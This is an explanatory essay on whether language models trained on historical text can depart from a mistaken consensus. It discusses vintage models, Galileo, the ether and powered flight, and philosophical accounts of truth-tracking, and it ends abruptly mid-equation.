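# Do Language Models Track Truth or Current Consensus?

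## Language models, their training text, and the meaning of consensus

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, called a corpus, and almost everything it can state about the world comes from what people wrote. People are sometimes wrong, and occasionally nearly everyone who writes about a subject is wrong in the same way. Can a model trained on such writing arrive at the truth, or will it repeat what the writers believed?

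Around 1900, physicists believed that a substance called the ether filled all space and carried light, because light behaves as a wave and waves seemed to need a medium. *Lord Kelvin vs. the Aether! (1901)* (2009), a blog post on the history of physics, describes the ether as perhaps the foremost scientific problem of the day. Physicists debated its properties, but few doubted that it existed. Physicists have since abandoned the idea. The model card for *GPT-1905*, a small language model, lists its training text as about 40 billion tokens (words and fragments of words) from books and newspapers published before 1905. That text covers Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron, which relies on an ether, but ends just before Einstein's special relativity, which does without one.

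The question is whether this model's answers track the truth, in the sense that they would change if the truth did. If someone asks it what light travels through, it will most likely say the ether, and more than one explanation would fit that answer. If the model only reproduces common wording, better evidence in the corpus would not change its answer until most authors had changed their minds, but if it somehow weighs the experiments and arguments it was trained on, a few decisive reports might be enough. Others ask the same question about a model trained in 1633, the year of Galileo's trial.

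In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) call models trained only on historical text "vintage" models, a term they credit to the researcher Owain Evans. The training corpus for their own model, talkie, is 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Such models are useful here because we know how the old arguments were settled, and the training text doesn't include the outcomes, provided no later text has slipped in.

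### How developers build a language model

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, document the process for TypewriterLM, whose corpus ends in 1913. They split the corpus into about 54 billion tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000. At every position in the text the model, a network with 7.24 billion adjustable numbers (its parameters), gives each of the 32,000 tokens a probability of coming next. The training program compares this forecast with the token that the author in fact wrote, and shifts the parameters slightly so that the actual token becomes more probable. This is next-token prediction. The quantity that training drives down is the cross-entropy loss:

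$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, N for the number of tokens, and $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$ for the probability that the model gave to the actual token $x_t$ after seeing the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the sum, and a token to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. The formula contains the text and the model's probabilities, and no term for whether the text is true. If 95 of 100 authors complete a given sentence with "ether" and five with something else, the loss on that sentence is lowest when the model gives "ether" a probability of 0.95. (Real contexts almost never recur word for word, so a model has to generalise from one context to another, and a good deal turns on how it does that.)

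The date after which no text entered the corpus is the training cutoff. Luo and colleagues checked theirs by measuring the loss on short descriptions of historical events, converted into bits per byte of text so that models with different vocabularies are comparable:

$$\text{BPB} = \frac{\text{summed loss on the passage}}{\ln 2 \times \text{length in bytes}}$$

TypewriterLM scored 1.235 on events before 1913 and 1.604 on later ones, meaning the later events were harder for it to predict. Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, shows no comparable rise across the same decades, so the later events are not inherently harder to predict.

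Text from after the cutoff can still get into the training data. Library catalogues sometimes date a whole series by its first volume, and an early version of TypewriterLM could explain the Civil Rights Act of 1964, apparently because the Journal of the House of Representatives was dated to 1789, when it began. Levine and colleagues report that talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such leaks are rare in Luo and colleagues' tests (under 1% of post-cutoff events, even on a lenient count), but they matter a great deal when the claim is that a model inferred something the writers of its training text did not know.

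Next-token prediction produces a base model, which continues documents. Given a question, it may answer it or write five more questions. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. The talkie team first trained its base model on questions and answers extracted from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. The team then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a judge scores them, and training makes the well-scored answers more probable. The judge can be a person, an automatic check such as a proof checker, or, as with talkie, another model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated how well talkie followed instructions, and the average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. Training with a judge from 2026 also passes on habits of 2026, and one earlier version of talkie wrote in listicles after this stage.

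Post-training also changes how much information from its corpus a model gives when questioned. Luo and colleagues asked several vintage models about events from before their cutoffs, and counted an answer only if it gave the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question. Talkie's base model met this standard for 2.9% of the events, and its post-trained version for 34.5%. Post-training probably taught the model more about how to answer questions than about history. Either way, a model's failure to answer is weak evidence about what it learned from its corpus.

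Everything above happens before anyone uses the model. In use, the model receives a prompt, which is the text it must continue or answer, and its parameters do not change. A prompt can greatly change what a model writes, but it does not remove what the model learned in training. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave GPT-4o passages from books published in 1905–1914 and told it to continue in the same style. A second model, which they had trained to estimate when prose was written, most often dated the results to the twenty-first century. Showing GPT-4o twenty examples instead of one did not help. So asking a modern model to behave like one from 1913 is not enough to make it do so.

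Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each new token depends on all the tokens before it, so these steps can change the final answer. Models can also use retrieval, in which a search program fetches documents and places them in the prompt. An assistant with retrieval can correctly report a discovery made last week even though its training ended a year ago, but this shows only that someone had already written about the discovery.

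### Fact, evidence, consensus and corpus frequency

The ether case involves four things that are easy to confuse. The first is the fact that light needs no medium. The second is the evidence available at the time, which included Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's failure in 1887 to detect any motion of the Earth through the ether, and Lorentz's theory, which explained that failure while keeping the ether. The third is the consensus, meaning what most people or most experts believed. The fourth is corpus frequency, meaning how often the claim is asserted in the training text. For a model with a cutoff of 1904, consensus and corpus frequency both favour the ether, and the evidence is mixed. In other subjects, these four agree and disagree in different ways.

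Medicine also later overturned the expert view of beriberi. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens note that reference works of 1905–1914 often explained it as a fungal disease, whereas it comes from a dietary deficiency. Evidence for a dietary cause already existed. In the 1890s the Dutch physician Christiaan Eijkman had reported that chickens fed on polished rice developed a very similar illness. A model of that period that could weigh evidence would have had some to consider, provided that its corpus included Eijkman's reports, which were in Dutch and German, or an English account of them.

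Popular belief and expert opinion can differ at the same time, so "consensus" is ambiguous unless we specify whose. For example, people consistently judge that others today are less kind and honest than people used to be, a belief researchers call the illusion of moral decline. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this belief with decades of repeated surveys, in which people's ratings of the morality of their own time stay roughly level, and with experiments suggesting that cooperation among strangers in the United States has increased. A model that learned about moral decline from ordinary conversation would give the opposite answer to one that learned about it from psychology journals, though both would be repeating a consensus.

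People seldom write down facts that everyone knows, such as that bananas are yellow. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) reports that texts attach a colour word less often to objects with one typical colour than to objects that come in several. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) describes the same reporting bias for events. Likely events are underrepresented in text and unlikely ones overrepresented, because writers leave out what readers already know. These facts therefore appear rarely in text even though everyone agrees on them. Models do not necessarily copy this distortion. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested PaLM and GPT-3, very large models at that time, on the typical colours of objects, and concluded that size alone had overcome some of the bias that smaller models amplified.

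Fiction, by contrast, contains many flat, detailed assertions that no author or reader believes. Levine and colleagues show a page of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* from talkie's training text, garbled by the scanning software, in which travellers approach the Emerald City. Even word counts can mislead. Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026), in *TimeCapsule*, counted 218 million masculine pronouns and 43.7 million feminine ones in their corpus of texts from 1800 to 1875, but nobody at the time would have thought that men outnumbered women five to one.

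A corpus with a cutoff of 1930 is mostly older than 1930, so how often a view appears in it reflects many decades of opinion. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, an essay on talkie, describes asking the model who is president of the United States. One answer is Herbert Hoover, which was right in 1930. Another is James Buchanan, with Lincoln expected to succeed him. This mixing of periods could leave a model some way behind the consensus at its own cutoff on questions where opinion had recently shifted.

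### What a corpus contains besides consensus

Specialist science is a small part of these corpora. Parliamentary and legal texts make up 37% of the documents in TimeCapsule's corpus, poetry, fiction and drama together about 16%, and science and natural philosophy 1.6%. TypewriterLM's corpus is almost entirely books from Harvard's library, some of them scientific, and Royal Society papers make up 0.13% of its tokens. Most of the text in these corpora was written by people other than the experts of the time, who were not writing to record what those experts agreed on.

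Much of that text is argument. Parliamentary records include speeches for and against a measure, and scientific papers often include data that later readers can keep even if they reject the conclusion. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of how well models represent the years 1831–1930. One of its questions is how central Thomas Macaulay, the British official, was to the rise of Western education in India. A report by a colonial government commission in 1882 describes his advocacy as decisive. The nationalist historian Baman Das Basu countered in 1922 that Indians had introduced Western education themselves and that the Hindu College existed long before Macaulay wrote. A corpus can contain both accounts, and which one a model reproduces may depend on whether the user asks for an official's view or a nationalist's.

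The training text also contains its writers' prejudices. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on Polish text from before 1918. Given a period phrase about "the Jewish question" in Galicia, the smaller of two models produced the hostile stereotype of the Jewish tavern-keeper. The larger one produced text in the style of a population study with invented figures, giving 700,000 foreign Jews in one line and 82,000 in the whole province three lines away. Given a neutral opening in the style of a news report, the larger model produced a birth notice. The prompt in the hostile case had named the topic, so the sample shows that a prompt can bring out the prejudice but does not measure how common it was. Yakura and colleagues note more generally that a conversation with a historical model does not establish what people of the period believed, since many of them never wrote anything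 that a library kept.

### What it means to say that a model believes something

A belief here is a stable disposition to answer and reason as if a claim were true. This definition implies nothing about consciousness. Philosophers have argued over whether models have beliefs in any fuller sense. *Are language models rational?* (2024) starts from the observation that models seem to know that Paris is the capital of France, and knowledge is a kind of belief. But it also points out that beliefs, unlike other mental representations, are held to a standard of truth. Cross-entropy loss measures how closely a model's predictions match the text, so one could suspect that training on it produces very good estimates of what people write and no beliefs at all. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) questions whether a model's internal representations count as beliefs if they do not guide its behaviour steadily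 from one prompt to the next.

That worry is open to experiment. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, took 500 cases in each of three settings: patients who might need a test for kidney disease, players in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. For every case they put 16 different prompts to each model. Some asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They then tested whether one number per case, *z*, between 0 and 1, could account for all 16 responses. For a yes-or-no decision *a* their model is

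$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a=1 \mid z) = \alpha + \beta\,\text{logit}(z)$$

where logit(*z*) is the logarithm of the odds *z*/(1−*z*), α sets how readily the model says yes, and β how sharply its choice depends on *z*. For the most capable models, a *z* inferred from some of the responses predicted the others well: it ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models did much worse. (The Polish model with its two incompatible population figures is an extreme case of having no settled view.) Smolin and Wilder conclude that "belief" is a useful description of how highly capable models behave in such settings. The method tests whether answers hang together, and a model that consistently and wrongly believed in the ether could pass it.

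They also let models reason for a while, split each run into several copies, and compared the copies' beliefs. Beliefs shifted noticeably as the models reasoned. So it can matter whether we ascribe a belief to the trained model or to a particular run, since a run may begin with the consensus view and end with a different one.

A model can also assert what it does not believe, most plainly when asked to play a part. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses lists of statements that are false by modern standards but that Charles Darwin would have accepted in about 1882. Its instructions for writing them suggest the ether, the theory that bad air causes disease, and phlogiston, though phlogiston is an odd choice because most chemists had given it up before Darwin was born. A modern model that says in Darwin's voice that bad air causes cholera has followed an instruction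 about whose opinions to give, so the statement alone is poor evidence of what the model believes.

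## The argument that a model can only repeat the consensus of its time

A modern model that blames cholera on bad air in Darwin's voice can drop the part and give the modern explanation. A model trained only on text from before 1840 has no modern explanation to go back to. Several researchers argue that it could not work one out either, and that today's models are in the same position about whatever people are wrong about now. The argument has four premises:

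1. Training fits the model to corpus frequency, so it learns to assert things about as often as its corpus asserts them.
2. Corpus frequency reflects consensus.
3. The model has no access to the world except through its corpus.
4. What looks like reasoning in its output is itself reproduced text.

If all four are true, then wherever the consensus is wrong, the model is wrong with it.

Premises 1 and 2 describe only where the model starts, and a child brought up on the same books would start there too. Premises 3 and 4 are needed to show that the model stays there. A person can escape a mistaken consensus by making new observations, which premise 3 rules out for the model, or by noticing that claims already in the books are inconsistent, which premise 4 rules out.

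Even a model that satisfied all four premises would sometimes contradict the consensus. If it gives "ether" a probability of 0.95 and samples its answers at random, it will write something else about 5 times in 100. Those answers do not track the truth, because the model would give them just as often if the ether existed.

### Galileo and the model of 1633

Two management researchers, Felin and Holweg (2024), give the fullest statement of the argument in *Theory Is All You Need*. They imagine a model trained in 1633 on everything published up to that year. If asked about Galileo's claim that the earth moves around the sun, they expect the model would answer that it is "delusional and in no way grounded in science". Its training data would include Aristotle, Ptolemy and the many textbooks that summarised them, along with Ptolemy's calculations, which predicted the positions of the planets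 well. Copernicus's book might be included too, but thousands of years of writing about a stationary earth would far outweigh it. They argue that the model has no measure of truth besides frequency, so when it says something true, it does so only because people have written the true claim more often than the false one.

Felin and Holweg add the harder case of Tycho Brahe, the leading astronomer of the generation before Galileo, who also published astrology that educated people read. They think the model would be more likely to endorse Brahe's astrology than Galileo's astronomy, and that it would have no way to determine which was the delusion. This goes beyond the point about majorities, because a model that sometimes sided with a minority would still need a way to choose the right one.

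They also consider three engineering remedies: retrieval from a selected set of sources, ensembles that combine different models or their outputs, and the "mixture of experts", a design that sends each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the network. In every case, they reply, the output still reflects what human experts have already said. (The "experts" in a mixture of experts are groups of parameters, and need not correspond to any human field of expertise.)

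Felin and Holweg support premise 4, that the model's reasoning is reproduced text, with experiments on well-known puzzles such as the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant decides whether to switch doors. When researchers changed the wording slightly, models made mistakes that were obvious to people. Felin and Holweg infer that the models had been repeating familiar solutions. The experiments, which date from 2024 or earlier, show that those models reasoned unreliably, but not that they did no reasoning at all.

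According to a footnote, future AI systems might replicate the human reasoning the article describes. This is hard to reconcile with the main text's claim that the limits are structural. If a model trained on past text cannot by its nature go beyond that text, a better model of the same kind couldn't either, and the footnote could only apply to other kinds of systems.

### What a careful reader in 1633 should have concluded

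Galileo was right that the earth circles the sun, but the evidence available in 1633 did not settle the matter. If the earth moves this way, the nearer stars should appear to shift slightly against the more distant ones over a year. Nobody had observed this shift, called stellar parallax. Copernicus's followers said this was because the stars were enormously far away, which was correct but could easily have looked like an excuse at the time. Friedrich Bessel first measured parallax convincingly in 1838, for a star whose shift is about a third of an arcsecond, far too small for Galileo's instruments to detect.

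Brahe had proposed a third system, in which the planets circle the sun while the sun circles a stationary earth. In 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope that Venus goes through a full set of phases, as the moon does, which is impossible in Ptolemy's system. But Venus circles the sun in both Brahe's system and Copernicus's, so the phases fitted both, and Brahe's also explained the missing parallax. The argument Galileo valued most, that the earth's motion causes the tides, was wrong. Johannes Kepler's tables of 1627, which used elliptical orbits around the sun, were a better argument. They were much more accurate than earlier tables, and in 1631 Pierre Gassendi watched Mercury cross the face of the sun on the day Kepler had predicted.

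A careful reader of these texts would have rejected Ptolemy and left the choice between Brahe and the Copernicans open, perhaps leaning towards Kepler. A model that confidently sided with Galileo would have reached the truth by going beyond its evidence, and we should not count that in its favour. It would be more useful to ask the model of 1633 whether Ptolemy was right. A model that followed raw frequency would defend him, because most of the texts do, while one that weighed the evidence would reject him because of the phases of Venus.

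Many astronomers had already done so by then, including Jesuits who adopted Brahe's system. So premise 2 fails in the very example meant to illustrate the argument. Felin and Holweg treat two thousand years of accumulated text as the scientific consensus of 1633, but expert opinion had moved and the bulk of the corpus had not. (The model talkie, with its cutoff of 1930, can name James Buchanan as president for a similar reason.)

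The astrology example has its own problem, because Galileo and Kepler both cast horoscopes. A model that accepted astrology in 1633 would have done no worse on that point than two of the best astronomers of the time. An essay from the Vatican Observatory agrees with Felin and Holweg that people can discern new truths and AI cannot, but it also points out that the imagined verdict on Galileo sounds familiar. In 1616 the Inquisition's own consultants judged the sun-centred theory "foolish and absurd in philosophy". Those consultants could reason and could have looked through a telescope, so premises 3 and 4 can't explain why they kept to the consensus.

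### Powered flight and beliefs that run ahead of the evidence

Felin and Holweg use the history of flight to explain what they think people have and models lack. In 1888 the American scientist Joseph LeConte argued that flying machines were impossible because no bird heavier than about 50 pounds can fly, the largest fliers struggle to take off, and a machine carrying a person would weigh far more. The astronomer Simon Newcomb added in 1901 that a condor is said to have trouble getting into the air after a heavy meal. Lord Kelvin is supposed to have called heavier-than-air machines impossible. That remark is hard to trace to a document, but he did decline to join the Aeronautical Society because he had no faith in aerial navigation. Otto Lilienthal, the German glider pioneer, had died in a crash in 1896, and Samuel Langley's piloted machine failed in public nine weeks before the Wright brothers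 flew in December 1903. A Bayesian is someone who adjusts beliefs in proportion to the evidence, and Felin and Holweg conclude that "no rational Bayesian should have believed in heavier-than-air flight".

Wilbur Wright still believed that human flight was possible. Felin and Holweg call this a data-belief asymmetry, meaning a belief that goes beyond the existing evidence or against it. Psychologists usually study such beliefs as errors, under names like confirmation bias. Felin and Holweg argue that new knowledge depends on them, because a person who holds such a belief will look for evidence that nobody else has a reason to collect. The Wrights studied how birds position their wings in a turn, whereas LeConte had looked at how much birds weigh. They divided flight into the problems of lift, propulsion and steering, built a wind tunnel to measure the lift of different wing shapes, and found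 that some of Lilienthal's figures were too high.

Before the Wrights ran their tests, the measurements they needed did not exist in any library, so even a model that weighed its whole corpus perfectly would have lacked them. This example adds to the numbered argument by showing that a model could reason well and remain stuck if someone still has to produce the decisive evidence.

But the evidence for flight in 1903 was stronger than Felin and Holweg suggest. Lilienthal had made about two thousand glides before the one that killed him. Langley's unmanned steam-powered aircraft flew more than half a mile in 1896, and the United States War Department later gave him $50,000 to build one that could carry a man. Heavier-than-air powered flight had therefore already worked on a small scale. It was still unclear whether anyone could control a larger machine and build a light enough engine for it.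 LeConte's rule about birds concerns what muscle can lift, so it has little bearing on petrol engines. Newcomb and Kelvin were eminent, but the people who worked on flight were more hopeful, so the consensus again depends on whom we ask. Someone who had read Langley and Lilienthal as well as LeConte could have thought flight fairly likely without any asymmetry between belief and data.

Felin and Holweg also support their contrast between people and models by comparing how each learns language. A child hears roughly 36.5 million words in its first five years, while the largest models of early 2024 trained on an estimated 13 trillion tokens. They take this to show that people bring something of their own to the data, which then becomes theories. They may be right, but the comparison shows that people can learn language from far fewer words than models need, which is a different ability from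 rejecting claims they hear or read.

### How often the contrarian is right

Galileo and the Wrights are famous because they were right, but most people who contradict the experts are wrong. Felin and Holweg acknowledge that they "opportunistically selected" the case of flight, and that it is hard to tell in advance whether an idea is delusional or ahead of its time.

Made-up numbers show how much the selection matters. Suppose that 1 in 200 claims that contradict expert consensus is true, and that a certain kind of supporting evidence turns up 20 times as often for the true ones as for the false ones. That is quite strong evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies the initial odds by this ratio:

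$$\frac{\Pr(\text{true}\mid E)}{\Pr(\text{false}\mid E)} = \frac{1}{199}\times 20 = \frac{20}{199}, \qquad \Pr(\text{true}\mid E)=\frac{20}{219}\approx 0.09$$

where *E* is the evidence. A contrarian claim with such evidence behind it is still only about 9% likely to be true. The same thing in whole numbers: of 20,000 contrarian claims, 100 are true and 19,900 are false. If 80% of the true ones have this evidence and 4% of the false ones do, we get 80 true claims and 796 false ones, or about ten mistakes for each discovery.

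So a model that sided with the consensus on every one of those 876 claims would usually be right, and its doing so would not show that it was ignoring the evidence. What matters is whether it changes its answer when the evidence gets better. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength raises the probability from 9% to about 67%, and a model that still held to the consensus at that point would be making a mistake. (The figure of 1 in 200 is only an illustration. The true rate surely differs between subjects and depends on what we count as a claim.)

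A good reply is that somebody must still test the 9% claims. If everyone drops them because they are probably false, nobody will collect the second piece of evidence, and the 80 true claims will stay undiscovered among the 796 false ones. A claim that we shouldn't believe can still be worth testing. At these odds, a test is worthwhile if the discovery would be worth more than about eleven times the cost of the test, assuming the test is decisive and a negative result is worth nothing.

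Felin and Holweg would say that belief makes people test ideas, and they propose measuring a belief by the willingness to act on it. That may well describe Wilbur Wright, who wrote of being "afflicted" with his belief in flight. I don't think it follows that a model needs such a belief to test an idea.

A model could put the chance at 9% and still recommend the experiment, and a laboratory could run it. The greater worry is that models may all neglect the same claims. Felin and Holweg note, in discussing business strategy, that people who use the same prediction machines will probably arrive at similar results. In 1903, by contrast, nobody had to persuade a single shared adviser that flight was worth trying.

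### Versions that locate the limit elsewhere

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, blames the way developers train and test models. In *The Einstein AI model*, Wolf (2025) recalls being an excellent student but then a mediocre researcher, because he found it hard to question what he had learned. He thinks developers are building the same kind of student, "yes-men on servers", and rewarding it with hard exams that have known answers. He gives the contrasting example of Copernicus, who, in machine-learning terms, went against his whole training set. Wolf wants tests of whether a model can challenge its own training data and make bold proposals from small hints. One possible test he mentions is asking a model a question whose answer is a discovery too recent to be in its corpus, which is discussed in the section on predicting discoveries after the training cutoff.

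Wolf says models will not produce scientific revolutions until someone finds a way to reward them for questioning what they learned in training, so he does not rule it out permanently. His examples also mix two kinds of discovery. Special relativity contradicted what physicists believed about time. Using CRISPR, a bacterial immune system, to edit genes contradicted very little, because it was a new use for something biologists already partly understood. A model could be good at finding new uses like this without ever contradicting an accepted belief.

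David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, thinks the problem is learning from human text at all, which is premise 3. He and the computer scientist Richard Sutton set out this view in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025). According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*, they predict that new systems will gain superhuman abilities mainly by acting and learning from the results, and that this experience will eventually far outgrow the supply of human data. *The Shape of the Ask* notes that Silver repeated the point in an interview with WIRED on 27 April 2026. He argues that a model trained by people who all believed the earth was flat would go on believing it if the model could not act in the world.

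Whether a model trained on the writing of people who believed the earth was flat would repeat their view depends on what else they wrote down. Their books might well record that a departing ship's hull disappears before its mast, and that travellers going south see stars that are invisible at home. Aristotle argued from the changing stars that the earth is round. A model that could reason from such reports would not need to make its own observations, so the flat-earth case requires premise 4 as well as premise 3. If nobody had recorded such evidence, premise 3 would be enough.

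AlphaGo shows that learning from results can lead a system away from expert consensus when something other than human opinion settles who is right. In its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, AlphaGo played a move, move 37, that expert commentators at first took for a mistake, and it went on to win. Wolf calls this a straight-A student's answer to a question already set by the rules of Go, and Fortune (2025) reports him saying that inventing such a game is the greater challenge. But the move contradicted what experts believed about good play, so it departed from consensus even if it was not a scientific revolution. A later section covers whether training on proofs, programs and experiments carries over to less tidy questions.

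In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind gives up part of premise 4 and defends a narrower claim. He distinguishes three kinds of inference. Induction finds general patterns in many observations, deduction derives what follows from premises, and abduction proposes a hypothesis to explain something surprising. He accepts that models are good at induction and improving fast at deduction, and he thinks a modern model given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. But he argues that the model could not have come up with those assumptions itself.

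His reason is that almost nothing in the data could have prompted them. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that gravitational mass equals inertial mass (a body's resistance to being accelerated), and Newton's theory had only one known error, a slight discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. Astronomers attributed this to an undiscovered planet, Vulcan, which was reasonable because they had found Neptune by explaining irregularities in the orbit of Uranus the same way. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had hardly any error to reduce. Einstein instead imagined someone falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity, and concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Zahavy thinks that this step depended on physical sensation, and that a model would need a simulated world in which it could intervene, for instance by cutting an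 elevator's cable. He proposes this remedy only for the physical sciences.

In Zahavy's case, unlike Galileo's or that of the ether, even someone who weighed all the published observations correctly would have stayed with Newton. This makes it a fair test of whether a model can invent, but a poor test of whether it tracks truth. Zahavy also allows that an AI might find the conflict between Maxwell's equations, which give light a fixed speed, and Newton's absolute time, much as a program flags a bug in code. He is right that finding an error is different from fixing it. But if a model had reported the conflict, physicists would already have learned that something they believed was false.

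His claim that models are "structurally incapable" of the jump rests mostly on Einstein's account of his own thinking, and he reports no experiment in which a model tried. He does not claim that models lack every kind of abduction. He describes ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require finding a hidden rule from two to five examples, as a test of the abductive step without the physical simulation. Felin and Holweg had cited the same test in 2024 as a challenge that exposed memorisation. By July 2026 ARC Prize, which runs it, had verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 on the original version. Guessing the rule of a coloured grid is very different from guessing that gravity is acceleration, but the ability models lack must now be narrower than forming hypotheses from a few examples.

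### Hunter's objections

Hunter (2024), in *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig*, criticises an early draft of the argument. He first points out that a prompt can make a model write against the consensus. Claude 3 Sonnet answered no when asked whether an ordinary table is conscious, but when told to be a creative scientist who develops theories of unexpected phenomena, it suggested that consciousness might arise from the interactions of the table's particles. The same instruction would presumably produce a defence of almost any odd claim, true or false, and a model playing a part need not believe what it writes. The example would help with Galileo and Brahe only if the model defended one more readily than the other for reasons connected with the evidence.

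Hunter's answer to premise 3 is better. He argues that an experiment is a sequence of actions, and that a model that can predict the next suitable word can in principle learn to predict the next suitable action. He agrees with Felin and Holweg that a model that cannot act on its surroundings cannot discover anything new about them. But he denies that learning by prediction prevents discovery, since a model trained that way can also operate equipment and read the results.

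On premise 4, Hunter compares logic with grammar. Small models produced ungrammatical babble, and larger ones picked up the rules of grammar without being programmed with them. He expected models to pick up the rules of logic next. Imitating published sentences gives correct grammar because almost all of them are grammatical, whereas imitating a mistaken consensus gives mistakes. But the comparison only needs the methods of argument in the corpus to be mostly sound, because a sound method can lead to a conclusion that its teachers would have rejected. People learn long division by copying worked examples, and then divide numbers that no textbook contains. The phrase "reproduced text" in premise 4 covers both copying conclusions and copying ways of reaching them, and only the first would tie the model to the consensus.

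### Cannot, do not by default, or do so less well than people

The conclusion has three versions of differing strength, each of which needs different evidence. The strongest is that models *cannot* depart from a mistaken consensus, except by chance. Felin and Holweg claim this in their main text, and Zahavy claims something close to it about new scientific premises. A single good counterexample would refute it, but one is hard to find because the true answer must be absent from both the corpus and the prompt, and the model must give it more reliably than chance would explain. In a counterexample to the claim that models cannot side with a correct minority, the answer may appear in the corpus, as Copernicus's would in a corpus from 1633, but the model's choice must depend on the evidence for it.

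A weaker conclusion, which is roughly Wolf's view, is that models do not depart from the consensus by default, though they could if someone prompted or trained them differently. Researchers could test this by asking a model ordinary questions and counting how often it agrees with a consensus that the available evidence contradicts. The result would depend on post-training as well as on the corpus, since companies train assistants to be helpful and agreeable.

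Models may also be worse than people at judging when to depart from consensus. A test of this should measure how many true contrarian claims a model accepts and how many false ones it rejects. A model that accepted every contrarian claim would accept all the true ones, but if 1 claim in 200 were true, it would also accept 199 false claims for each true one. The test should compare the model with ordinary experts who have the same books and the same amount of time, because nearly every scientist of their day would also fail if the only standard were Galileo and Wilbur Wright.

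## What it means to track truth rather than consensus

A departure from consensus is worth something only if it depends on the truth. The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, a chapter abridged from his *Philosophical Explanations* of 1981, defines that dependence by asking what a person would have believed if the facts had been different. Suppose that a claim *p* is true and that someone believes it. The belief tracks the truth if it also meets two conditions:

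1. If *p* were false, the person would not believe it.
2. If *p* were true, the person would believe it.

The second condition requires the person to believe *p* in the actual situation and also in slightly different ones where *p* is still true. Nozick illustrates it with a case from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. Somebody kills a country's dictator, the newspapers report it in their first edition, and then all of them falsely deny it. One man misses the denials and goes on believing the truth. If he had seen them, he would have believed them like everyone else, so his belief does not track the truth. A model whose corpus contained the first edition but none of the later ones would be in his position, right about the dictator only because of which editions a library had kept.

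A standard objection concerns a grandmother who sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill or dead, the family would tell her he was well to spare her feelings, and she would believe them. Her belief therefore fails the first condition, yet she surely knows he is well, because she is looking at him. Nozick himself replied in the full book that the method should be held fixed. If the grandson were ill and she judged by looking, she would not believe he was well.

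For a model, we have to decide what counts as the method. If we hold the finished parameters fixed, the model fails trivially, because nothing that happens in the world can change its answer to a given prompt. It makes more sense to hold the training procedure and the way of asking fixed and let the corpus vary. We then ask whether the model would still assert the claim if the claim were false and developers had trained the model in the same way on whatever people would have written in that case.

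Another objection, which is harder to answer, is that people can know something even if they would still believe it were it false. In an example by Ernest Sosa that Melchior (2021) discusses, Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his building and believes that it is now in the basement. He would believe this even if the bag had snagged on the way down, but most people would say he knows where it is. One reply is that bags hardly ever snag, so if the bag were not in the basement, the most likely reason would be that Ernie had never dropped it, and then he would not believe it was there. Models have many beliefs of this kind. In June, a model with a January training cutoff will describe the Eiffel Tower as standing, and would do so even if the tower had collapsed in March.

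In an encyclopedia entry on the book *Philosophical Explanations*, Wolff (1998) reports that many philosophers consider one consequence of this definition absurd. Someone can know "*p* and *q*" without knowing *q*, because the situations in which the conjunction is false differ from those in which *q* is false. This counts against tracking as a definition of knowledge. It matters less for models, where the useful part of the idea is asking what would change the answer.

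### When writers notice a change and when they do not

For anyone who learns from text, "if the claim were false" can mean two things. The first is that the fact is different and writers notice. If France had moved its capital to Lyon in 2015, millions of documents would mention it, and a model trained on them would answer Lyon. The second is that the fact is different and nobody notices. The reference works that described beriberi as a fungal disease in 1910 would have contained the same sentences if it had been one. A model that repeated them would be wrong, and would have been right only by luck if the disease had been fungal.

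*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) gives an example that doesn't involve consensus. The sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" may come from a calibrated laboratory test, or from a model that wrote it because numbers like that are common in such reports. The sentence means the same thing in both cases. But if the sample had contained 5 mg, the laboratory would have reported 5 mg, while the model would still have written 3.2 mg.

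We can put the dependence on writers into an equation. Let *F* mean that a claim is true, *C* that the consensus accepts it, and *M* that the model asserts it. If the truth of the claim affects the model only through the consensus, then

$$\Pr(M\mid F)-\Pr(M\mid \neg F)=\big[\Pr(M\mid C)-\Pr(M\mid \neg C)\big]\times\big[\Pr(C\mid F)-\Pr(C\mid \neg F)\big]$$

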